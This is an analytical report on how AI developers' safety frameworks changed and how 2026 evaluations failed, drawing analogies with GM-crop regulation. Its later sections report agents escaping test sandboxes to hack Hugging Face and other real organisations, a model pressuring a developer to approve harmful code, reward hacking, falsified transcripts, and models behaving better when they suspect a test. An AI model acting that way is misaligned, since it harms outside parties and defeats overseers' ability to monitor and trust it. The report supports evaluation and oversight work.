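Anthropic began by worrying mainly that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Google DeepMind began with autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* committed the company to regular tests in several "Tracked Risk Categories". In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed these as cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with potential "unknown unknowns".

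The main changes since then are as follows.

| Date and text | Added | Dropped or weakened | Stated reason | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024, Anthropic, version 2.0** | automation of AI research | self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | a year's experience with the policy | use of the first version |
| **February 2025, Google DeepMind, version 2.0** | deception by the model; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | autonomy as a separate area | work with outside experts and use of the first version | published experiments on deceptive models |
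| **March 2025, Anthropic, version 2.1** | help for state weapons programmes | none apparent | a clearer match between abilities and safeguards | no obvious trigger |
| **April 2025, OpenAI, version 2** | self-improvement; research on models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards | persuasion; a promised search for new risks | testing, expert feedback and new research | a year of tests, including on persuasion |
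| **July 2025, EU Code of Practice** | four risks that signatories must assess | two risks named in the first draft | duties under the EU's AI Act | lobbying over the drafts |
| **September 2025, Google DeepMind, version 3.0** | harmful manipulation | detail on monitoring after release | the company's research on manipulation | that research, and the EU Code |
| **February 2026, Anthropic, version 3.0** | regular risk reports | the promise to pause on its own | pausing alone may not help if competitors carry on | growing competition |
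| **August 2026, OpenAI, rewrite announced** | more attention to training and testing | (still being written in late September) | models nearing or crossing the old thresholds | a break-in by OpenAI's own agents |

The lists of questions have mostly grown, but all three developers also dropped or weakened something. Anthropic's 2026 change concerns what the company will do about a bad answer, so it is only indirectly relevant to how the questions have changed.

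In a single revision of its safety policy, Google DeepMind added a harm to its list and weakened its commitment to revisit its safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026), by researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates developers' safety policies, compares the two versions. In the older one, the company said it would update its safety case by further attacking its own models and revising its threat models. In the newer one, it says that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary".

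### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) reduced the Tracked Categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its announcement, OpenAI introduced five Research Categories for abilities that might become dangerous but did not yet qualify for tracking. One is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion was in neither group. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

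Under OpenAI's new rules, an ability counted only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company never explained which criteria the excluded risks failed.

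The last test is the most likely one, since false beliefs usually spread slowly and people can correct some of them. But a regulator with the same rule could have refused to ask about small repeated doses of insecticide, which also cause harm slowly. Requiring a danger to be measurable is even riskier, because it can exclude questions that nobody yet knows how to answer.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a framework that can stop a model's release should probably concentrate on catastrophes. The EU similarly moved the risks of herbicides from GM law to pesticide law. However, the first framework set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model, and the newer arrangements have no such limit. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company has its own responsibility even if society has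 to deal with many aspects of persuasion, and he wanted persuasion restored at least as a Research Category.

OpenAI removed the persuasion question even though it had rated its GPT-4o model a "medium" risk for persuasion, by a small margin, in August 2024. That rating still allowed release, but it was hardly a reason to stop asking. Learning therefore does not explain the removal very well, since one would expect OpenAI to have dropped the question after tests found no effect.

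According to Fortune (2025), some people outside OpenAI praised the company for clearer categories and for its attention to models that evade safeguards. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, generally welcomed the update but criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of *fine-tuned* models, which are models adjusted with extra training.

Another omission from the 2025 version has drawn less notice but may matter more. According to Stelling and colleagues, the first framework called its categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a permanent effort to find new ones. Someone was therefore responsible for looking for risks the framework had missed. Stelling and colleagues give the 2025 version almost no credit for anything similar.

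### The EU puts manipulation back

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer covers that risk.

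The Code also narrowed while experts were drafting it. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. Companies lobbied for a lighter text, and neither risk is among the final four. Signatories must still look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. This requirement is closer to a compulsory search for missing questions than anything in the developers' frameworks.

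Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list ten weeks after the Code appeared. It attributed the addition to its research on how AI systems manipulate people. That may be true, but the company had just signed the Code and would have had a reason to add the category anyway.

Within about five months, one developer removed the subject, European officials made it compulsory and another developer added it, all with access to much the same research. This is the pattern expected of a value conflict rather than of learning, as described earlier. The different decisions could also reflect different purposes, since OpenAI designed its framework for extreme harms and the AI Act covers broader ones.

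### Dangers before a model's release

Most early questions were about what people could do with a model after its release or theft. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at its highest level of danger, "Critical". In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

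On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two signs of growing risk: this incident, and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. The company said its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in.

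Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports OpenAI's view that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* goes further, reporting that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were too weak. This would be a clear example of a failed background assumption, but it is the outlet's paraphrase and should not count as an admission by OpenAI. The wider scope also requires more computing, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra amount needed for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

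Meanwhile, the old framework stayed in use, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it on 1 September to designate Astra the company's first Critical model. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

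OpenAI's latest revision came after an incident, but the question had already been raised. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover internal use of their models. The governor signed the law in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. Using a finished model inside the company differs somewhat from testing an unfinished one, so the law only partly supports the claim that developers could have asked the question sooner.

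### What 210 benchmarks test for

Researchers also write their own lists of questions as *benchmarks*, standard sets of tests for comparing models by their scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps what the literature on a subject covers. It reviews 210 benchmarks that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI and sorts them by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

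| Class | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known knowns** | confirmed risks that people already watch for | fixed prompts that try to get a model to break its rules | 170 (81%) |
| **Known unknowns** | expected risks that people do not fully understand | automated searches for new prompts of this kind | 33 (16%) |
| **Unknown knowns** | documented problems that safety tests ignore | a model that fails on data unlike its training data | 5 (2%) |
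| **Unknown unknowns** | behaviour that nobody foresaw | "herding" among models that interact | 2 (1%) |

The third class is the most interesting for the claim that hidden assumptions delay the recognition of risks. The published research on caesium in peat would belong there. The count of five probably understates the attention these problems get, because many researchers study how models fail on unfamiliar data without calling their work safety research, and Yu and colleagues counted only benchmarks that met their definition of AI safety.

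The percentages describe published research and don't measure how often developers run each benchmark. One widely used test may matter more than fifty unused ones. The classes also depend on judgement, since an automated search for new prompts could reasonably count as a test for a known risk.

Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark come with a statement of the risks it leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks had something like this. Adding one takes little effort, and it would at least stop people from reading a good score as proof of general safety.

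### Could a benchmark measure the last class?

Strictly speaking, a benchmark cannot test for unknown failures, because its designers have to say what counts as a failure before they can score it. The two benchmarks in the last class are better understood as ways of searching for such failures. In one, researchers had a language model write large numbers of test questions and then looked for surprising patterns in the answers. In the other, several models competed or cooperated in games. Any failure found this way could then go into an ordinary benchmark, so the last class will always be nearly empty, however much people search.

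Researchers can, however, measure how good people are at searching. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not see the model's training data or internal workings, failed. As in Gallop's torpedo experiment, the organisers knew the answer in advance. But here they had to invent the flaw themselves, so success shows only that people can find a strange goal of a kind that somebody has already imagined.

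Another approach is to estimate the number of missed problems from how much two searches overlap. Suppose one team finds 20 problems with a model, a second team finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists.

1. The second team found half of the first team's problems (10 out of 20).
2. If it is equally good at finding all other problems, its 15 are half of the total, which is therefore about 30.
3. The teams found 25 different problems between them, so about 5 remain.

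This method works only if the two teams search independently. If they have the same training and blind spots, they will tend to find the same problems, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. It is therefore least reliable for the shared assumptions that Longino worried about.

### How twelve developers justify their omissions

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. The lowest overall score was 8 per cent, for Cohere, and the highest was 34 per cent, for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

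Three of the criteria bear directly on missing questions.

- *Does the company explain why it leaves risks out?* Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, scored above 10 per cent.
- *Does it commit to an open-ended search for unknown risks?* Nine companies scored 0 and the others at most 10 per cent. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA mention that tests may reveal new or emerging risks, but none describes a process for finding them.
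- *Does it state the assumptions behind its protections against loss of control?* Google DeepMind got 50 per cent for acknowledging that such protections depend on assumptions. Ten of the twelve got 10 per cent or less.

For GM crops, the EU rules of 2018 make a statement of assumptions compulsory.

Cohere left out some risks, including models that replicate themselves, saying that studies of these risks were "limited in their methodological maturity". That is a fair description of much of the research, but immature research on a risk is weak evidence that the risk is small. If every company waited for better studies before asking about these risks, fewer people would have a reason to do those studies.

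Meta did somewhat better on risks that appear after release. It describes workshops for thinking of new threats and says it may add new areas of risk. But according to Stelling and colleagues, the process for adding them starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so Meta could overlook a model that makes one difficult step much easier.

The scores are based only on the text of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and the reports that companies publish with each model, because a single test is not a commitment to keep testing. Anthropic therefore gets no credit for the open-ended attacks on its own models that it described in 2022. A score of 0 for unknown risks means that a company has not promised to search for them, which is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

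The opposite error is also possible, since a company can promise a search and then do it badly or not at all. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the report that its draft framework had promised. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. They publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check G42's. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, not its 2026 rewrite.

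### From test results to real use

The risk from an AI model depends not only on its abilities but also on who uses it, what tools it has and which other systems it is connected to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly measure what a model can do and use this as a stand-in for risk. In the older four-step method of risk assessment, this would be hazard identification with little exposure assessment. Many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their products, long after the developer's tests.

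The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report calls this problem an "evaluation gap".

Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction for one part of the gap. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a test by how common such requests are in real conversations:

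exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of test requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05 per cent of requests were about self-harm and 5.93 per cent were sexual.

1. For self-harm, 0.022 × 0.0005 is about 1 in 100,000 requests.
2. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 900 in 100,000.

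The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the estimated exposure differs about 800-fold. Yu and colleagues' table contains two mistakes. It gives about 120 in 100,000 for sexual content, and it gives 1,150 for violence and extremism, where their figures imply about 150. Their general point holds after correction. The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, and it does not account for how harmful each answer is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

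Developers increasingly ask how much risk a model adds, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they use different comparators, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. The choice of comparator was also a problem with Bt maize. Suppose a company accepts each new model if it is at most 10 per cent riskier than the last. After ten releases, these small increases could bring the risk to 2.6 times the original. A fixed comparator, such as the tools people had before these models existed, would prevent this.

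Ziosi and colleagues also warn that published catalogues of AI risks can seem complete when they are not. Developers should probably use them anyway, because the fault-tree experiments suggest that people overlook more when they work from a shorter list.

### Revision in months and in decades

OpenAI used its first framework for 16 months and its second for another 16 before it announced a rewrite. Google DeepMind revised its list twice in the same length of time. The EU's laws on GM crops lasted 8 to 17 years before each major change. In calendar time, AI developers have therefore revised their questions roughly ten times as fast as the EU.

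Much of this difference arises because a company can publish a new policy whenever its leaders approve one, while a European law has to pass the Parliament and the Council. Companies can also drop questions easily, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion without needing a legislative vote. The EU Code would be a fairer comparison with GM law, but it is too recent to have a history of revisions.

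AI developers may have been slower than European officials to change their questions, if the pace is measured by new products instead of years. OpenAI released at least four major models under its first list, including GPT-4o and o1. European officials approved only a handful of GM crops for growing in more than thirty years, and the law changed three times in that period.

The speed of revision also does not show whether the new questions were good ones. Researchers could check this for herbicide-tolerant crops in the British field trials. Nobody has run a comparable trial of an AI model with and without one of the listed abilities, and the developer would probably have replaced both the model and the list before anyone could finish one.

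## AI evaluations whose background assumptions failed

People who test an AI model have to make assumptions about the test as well as the model. They usually assume that the model can't get out of the test environment, that the scoring is correct, that a pass shows the skill they wanted to measure, and that the model would act the same way in ordinary use. In 2026, each of these assumptions failed or came into serious doubt in at least one important evaluation. In most of these cases somebody had seen the problem before, which makes them more like the Lake District caesium than the old refrigerants.

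### The test environment is isolated

To test how well a model can hack, evaluators switch off its safeguards and ask it to break into simulated computers. This is safe only if the model can't reach real ones. OpenAI ran such tests in *sandboxes*, virtual computers meant to be sealed off from the internet and from each other. Models could still install software through an internal service, and that service had internet access.

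According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out through this service in July and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with their test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate. The three investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

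The exact software flaws were unknown beforehand, but the general danger was not. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report.

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
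- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software service, staff found that somebody had taken over its administrator account.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed the tests with some repairs in place.
- On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

OpenAI therefore had direct evidence against its assumption about six weeks before it resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warnings and failed to act on them, which seems fair. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

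Anthropic's failure was closer to ordinary ignorance. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left a connection open. Neither company knew about the connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic accepts that a careful check of the connections before testing would have helped to reveal the problem, so it could have removed this ignorance with fairly little effort.

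Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Staff found these transcripts while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate probably depends mostly on how many of the environments had a live internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts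 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code. AISI knew the model could reach the internet, but relied on it to stay within its task.

All three organisations changed their procedures. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised more monitoring and stricter checks of its contractors. AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. OpenAI built stricter barriers and now requires automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

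### The scoring is correct

SWE-bench, published in 2023, is a benchmark of real programming problems. The model gets the code of an existing program and a description of a bug to fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Evaluators who use the score assume that these tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones.

OpenAI found early on that many tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming ability, did not reliably show whether a fix was correct. Some were so specific that they could reject a correct fix. For *SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that programming ability was a key factor in deciding whether a model had reached "medium" risk for autonomy. A scoring error could therefore affect a safety decision.

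In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. It had picked problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). If the tests for those 82 problems reject every correct fix that differs from the expected one, a programmer who fixed all 500 bugs in other ways would score at most about 84 per cent. The company also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. The two errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much for a given model.

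OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it only afterwards. OpenAI reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are flawed. If every flawed task rejected all correct answers, a model could legitimately score no more than about 70 per cent. Since the best models scored 80.3 per cent, they must have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks, unless the estimate is too high. They may have memorised the expected answers, guessed what the tests checked for, or benefited from tests that were too lenient.

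OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to fix the known problem of tests that reject correct answers, but the benchmark still relied on the assumption that one round of expert review had been enough. For a safety decision, such tests do more harm than they seem to, because they make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

### A success shows the intended ability

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models later involved in the break-in. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

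The choice matters a lot. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, passes four by cheating and fails two.

1. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, so its time horizon is below 16 hours.
2. If evaluators discard the cheating attempts, it succeeded in 4 of 6, so the horizon is above 16 hours.
3. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded in 8 of 10, so the horizon is much longer.

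None of these is fully right. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, although it probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard. METR did not consider the June figures robust, and had already said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

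Researchers had long known about this kind of cheating, called *reward hacking*. OpenAI points to its own work from about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. More recently, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of a METR report from May, reported cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. METR was therefore acting on a known problem when it published three values, which informed readers better than any one of them would have alone.

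The Hugging Face case shows how the same assumption can undermine a safety test. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They carried on because they expected the scorer to check how they had got it, but OpenAI's version didn't check this and would have passed them. The score would then have measured their ability to get round the test, which is also dangerous but is different from the ability the test was meant to measure.

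Reading the transcripts is not a fully reliable remedy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team checked. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that look at how a model completed a task, and is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken.

### The model behaves in tests as it does in use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test item as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

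In September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers had trained OpenAI's o3 to stop hiding things from its users, and the rate of such behaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when models are not being tested.

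Anthropic had a similar problem a year later. It placed models in deliberately weak sandboxes and recorded how often they used files or passwords left outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real behaviour harder to predict.

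A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Let r be the rate of misbehaviour when a model does not recognise the test, and a the share of scenarios in which it does. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If training changed nothing, r would still be 39 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 would need to recognise 92 per cent of the tests to bring the observed rate down to 3.1 per cent. That share seems high, so training probably caused at least part of the drop. But counting how often a model says it suspects a test gives only a lower limit for a, the share of tests it recognises, because a model can react to signs of a test without writing about them.

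Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

The 2026 incidents also included the opposite mistake, in which a model takes a real environment for a test. In one of Anthropic's three cases, Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing a harmful program would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was 2026, and published the program, which ran on 15 real systems.

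AISI found that telling Mythos 5 explicitly that a real person was on the other side did not lower the rate of attacks, according to the Italian news report *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, published by TecnoAndroid. Either the model did not accept this, or the talk of simulations was more of an excuse than a cause.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test with more than 1,700 scenarios in weak sandboxes. Recent Claude models looked or went outside the sandbox 21 to 32 per cent of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate dropped to about 2 per cent or less. Stating the rules therefore seems useful, but a test with clear rules provides little evidence of how models behave when users state none.

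Fixing one assumption can weaken another. AISI's decision to disconnect its tests from the internet protects the public, but makes the tests less like real use and perhaps easier for models to recognise. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk to the public. A convincing imitation of the internet would help with both, but it would be expensive, and the most capable models may still recognise it as an imitation.

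### An assumption register for one evaluation

The register below is for ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the break-in. It uses only evidence that existed at OpenAI by 7 July 2026, the day the tests resumed.

| Assumption | Evidence by 7 July | Effect if false | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents cannot reach the internet** | OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents had got out in May | harm to real organisations; agents can look up answers | ask a separate team to break out before each series of runs |
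| **Agents work alone** | OpenAI intended this, but staff had seen the message board | one agent's discovery helps hundreds of others; scores no longer measure single agents | plant a unique phrase in one sandbox and search for it in others |
| **Every task has a solution** | no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | scores are too low; agents look for other ways to pass | confirm a solution to each task, or remove it |
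| **A correct answer shows hacking skill** | the scorer checked only the answer | scores are too high, or measure something else | examine how agents got a sample of their correct answers |
| **Staff will notice trouble and stop the run** | they had let the run continue after the June alert | small failures grow | stage a false escape and time the response |

The row about impossible tasks would probably have got less attention than it deserves. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Removing only the tasks that a human expert could not solve would have made more sense than removing all 198, because the hardest tasks are the ones that reveal a new dangerous ability.

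The assumptions in these rows also affect each other. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for a way out of its sandbox, and an agent that does get out causes less damage if it can't tell hundreds of others how to do the same.

This register depends less on hindsight than the one for the 1994 oilseed rape, because OpenAI's staff had recorded most of the evidence within the previous six weeks. Hindsight still affects the choice of rows. In early July, someone could easily have written a row about agents stealing the model itself, which did not happen, and left out the one about impossible tasks. The evidence was also scattered across several teams, so somebody would have needed the authority to collect it.

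### Which lessons carry over from GM crops

The choice of comparator matters as much for AI models as it did for Bt maize. OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This reduces the risk to customers, but the break-in happened in a test without those protections, and OpenAI will keep running such tests. Assessors need to compare models under all the conditions in which people use them.

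Unequal scrutiny, as in the lacewing dispute, also occurs in AI evaluations. OpenAI's first SWE-bench audit examined only problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that rejected correct answers but was poorly suited to finding tests that accepted wrong ones. A random sample of passes and failures would have been fairer. Anthropic likewise searched its old hacking tests only after another company's accident, although one of the incidents it found was by then six months old.

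Outside critics were useful even before they published anything, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR. But they investigate companies by invitation. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who stand by their conclusions but write that they were conscious that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced their drafting. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October, Anthropic could veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, but a critic whose work a company can veto does not have the equal standing that Longino's conditions require.

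This has begun to improve. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors since October, and that they may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic can presumably withdraw this access, so a legal right to it would be stronger. METR also wants independent investigators to trace the causes of such incidents, and The Decoder says this could take weeks or months.

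Setting reopening triggers is perhaps the easiest lesson to apply. If OpenAI had decided in advance that any unauthorised internet access would halt a test, the staff on call in June would not have had to make that judgement themselves. When one of its most severe alerts fires, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule specifies who must act and when, as a good trigger should, but it only stops the run. Someone must also be responsible for asking what the alert implies about the next test.

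Long field studies like the British crop trials do not carry over well to AI, because the models change too quickly. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months, and the measured rate of sandbox-breaking fell by more than 90%. Evidence about how training goes wrong stays useful for longer than evidence about any one model, as the ten-year history of reward hacking shows. Assessors should therefore record types of failure and training methods as well as individual models.

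Another difference is that a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, and a crop cannot. The closest precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. American regulators exposed this in 2015 after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can develop the ability to detect tests without anyone intending it.

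Developers can also make a test less informative by training on it. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic had given its newer models extra training against breaking rules, and one of the researchers behind Siren thought this could be a main reason for their better results. If the training scenarios closely resemble the test, a good score shows mainly that the model has learned to handle that kind of scenario. Ecologists could use the same method every year to measure how many weeds survive in a field, because measuring them does not change how the crop behaves. AI evaluators need to keep some tests out of training and replace them regularly.

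AI evaluators have one advantage over ecologists, which is that they can save an exact copy of a model, rerun it thousands of times with one condition changed, and search old records for a problem nobody had thought of when the records were made. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look. Ecologists could not rerun the summer of 1996 to see whether rape hybrids had recovered their fertility. But the records AI evaluators search can be unreliable. AISI found that Mythos 5's written reasoning often wrongly described its real targets as simulated, which could make a dangerous action look harmless to anyone monitoring it.
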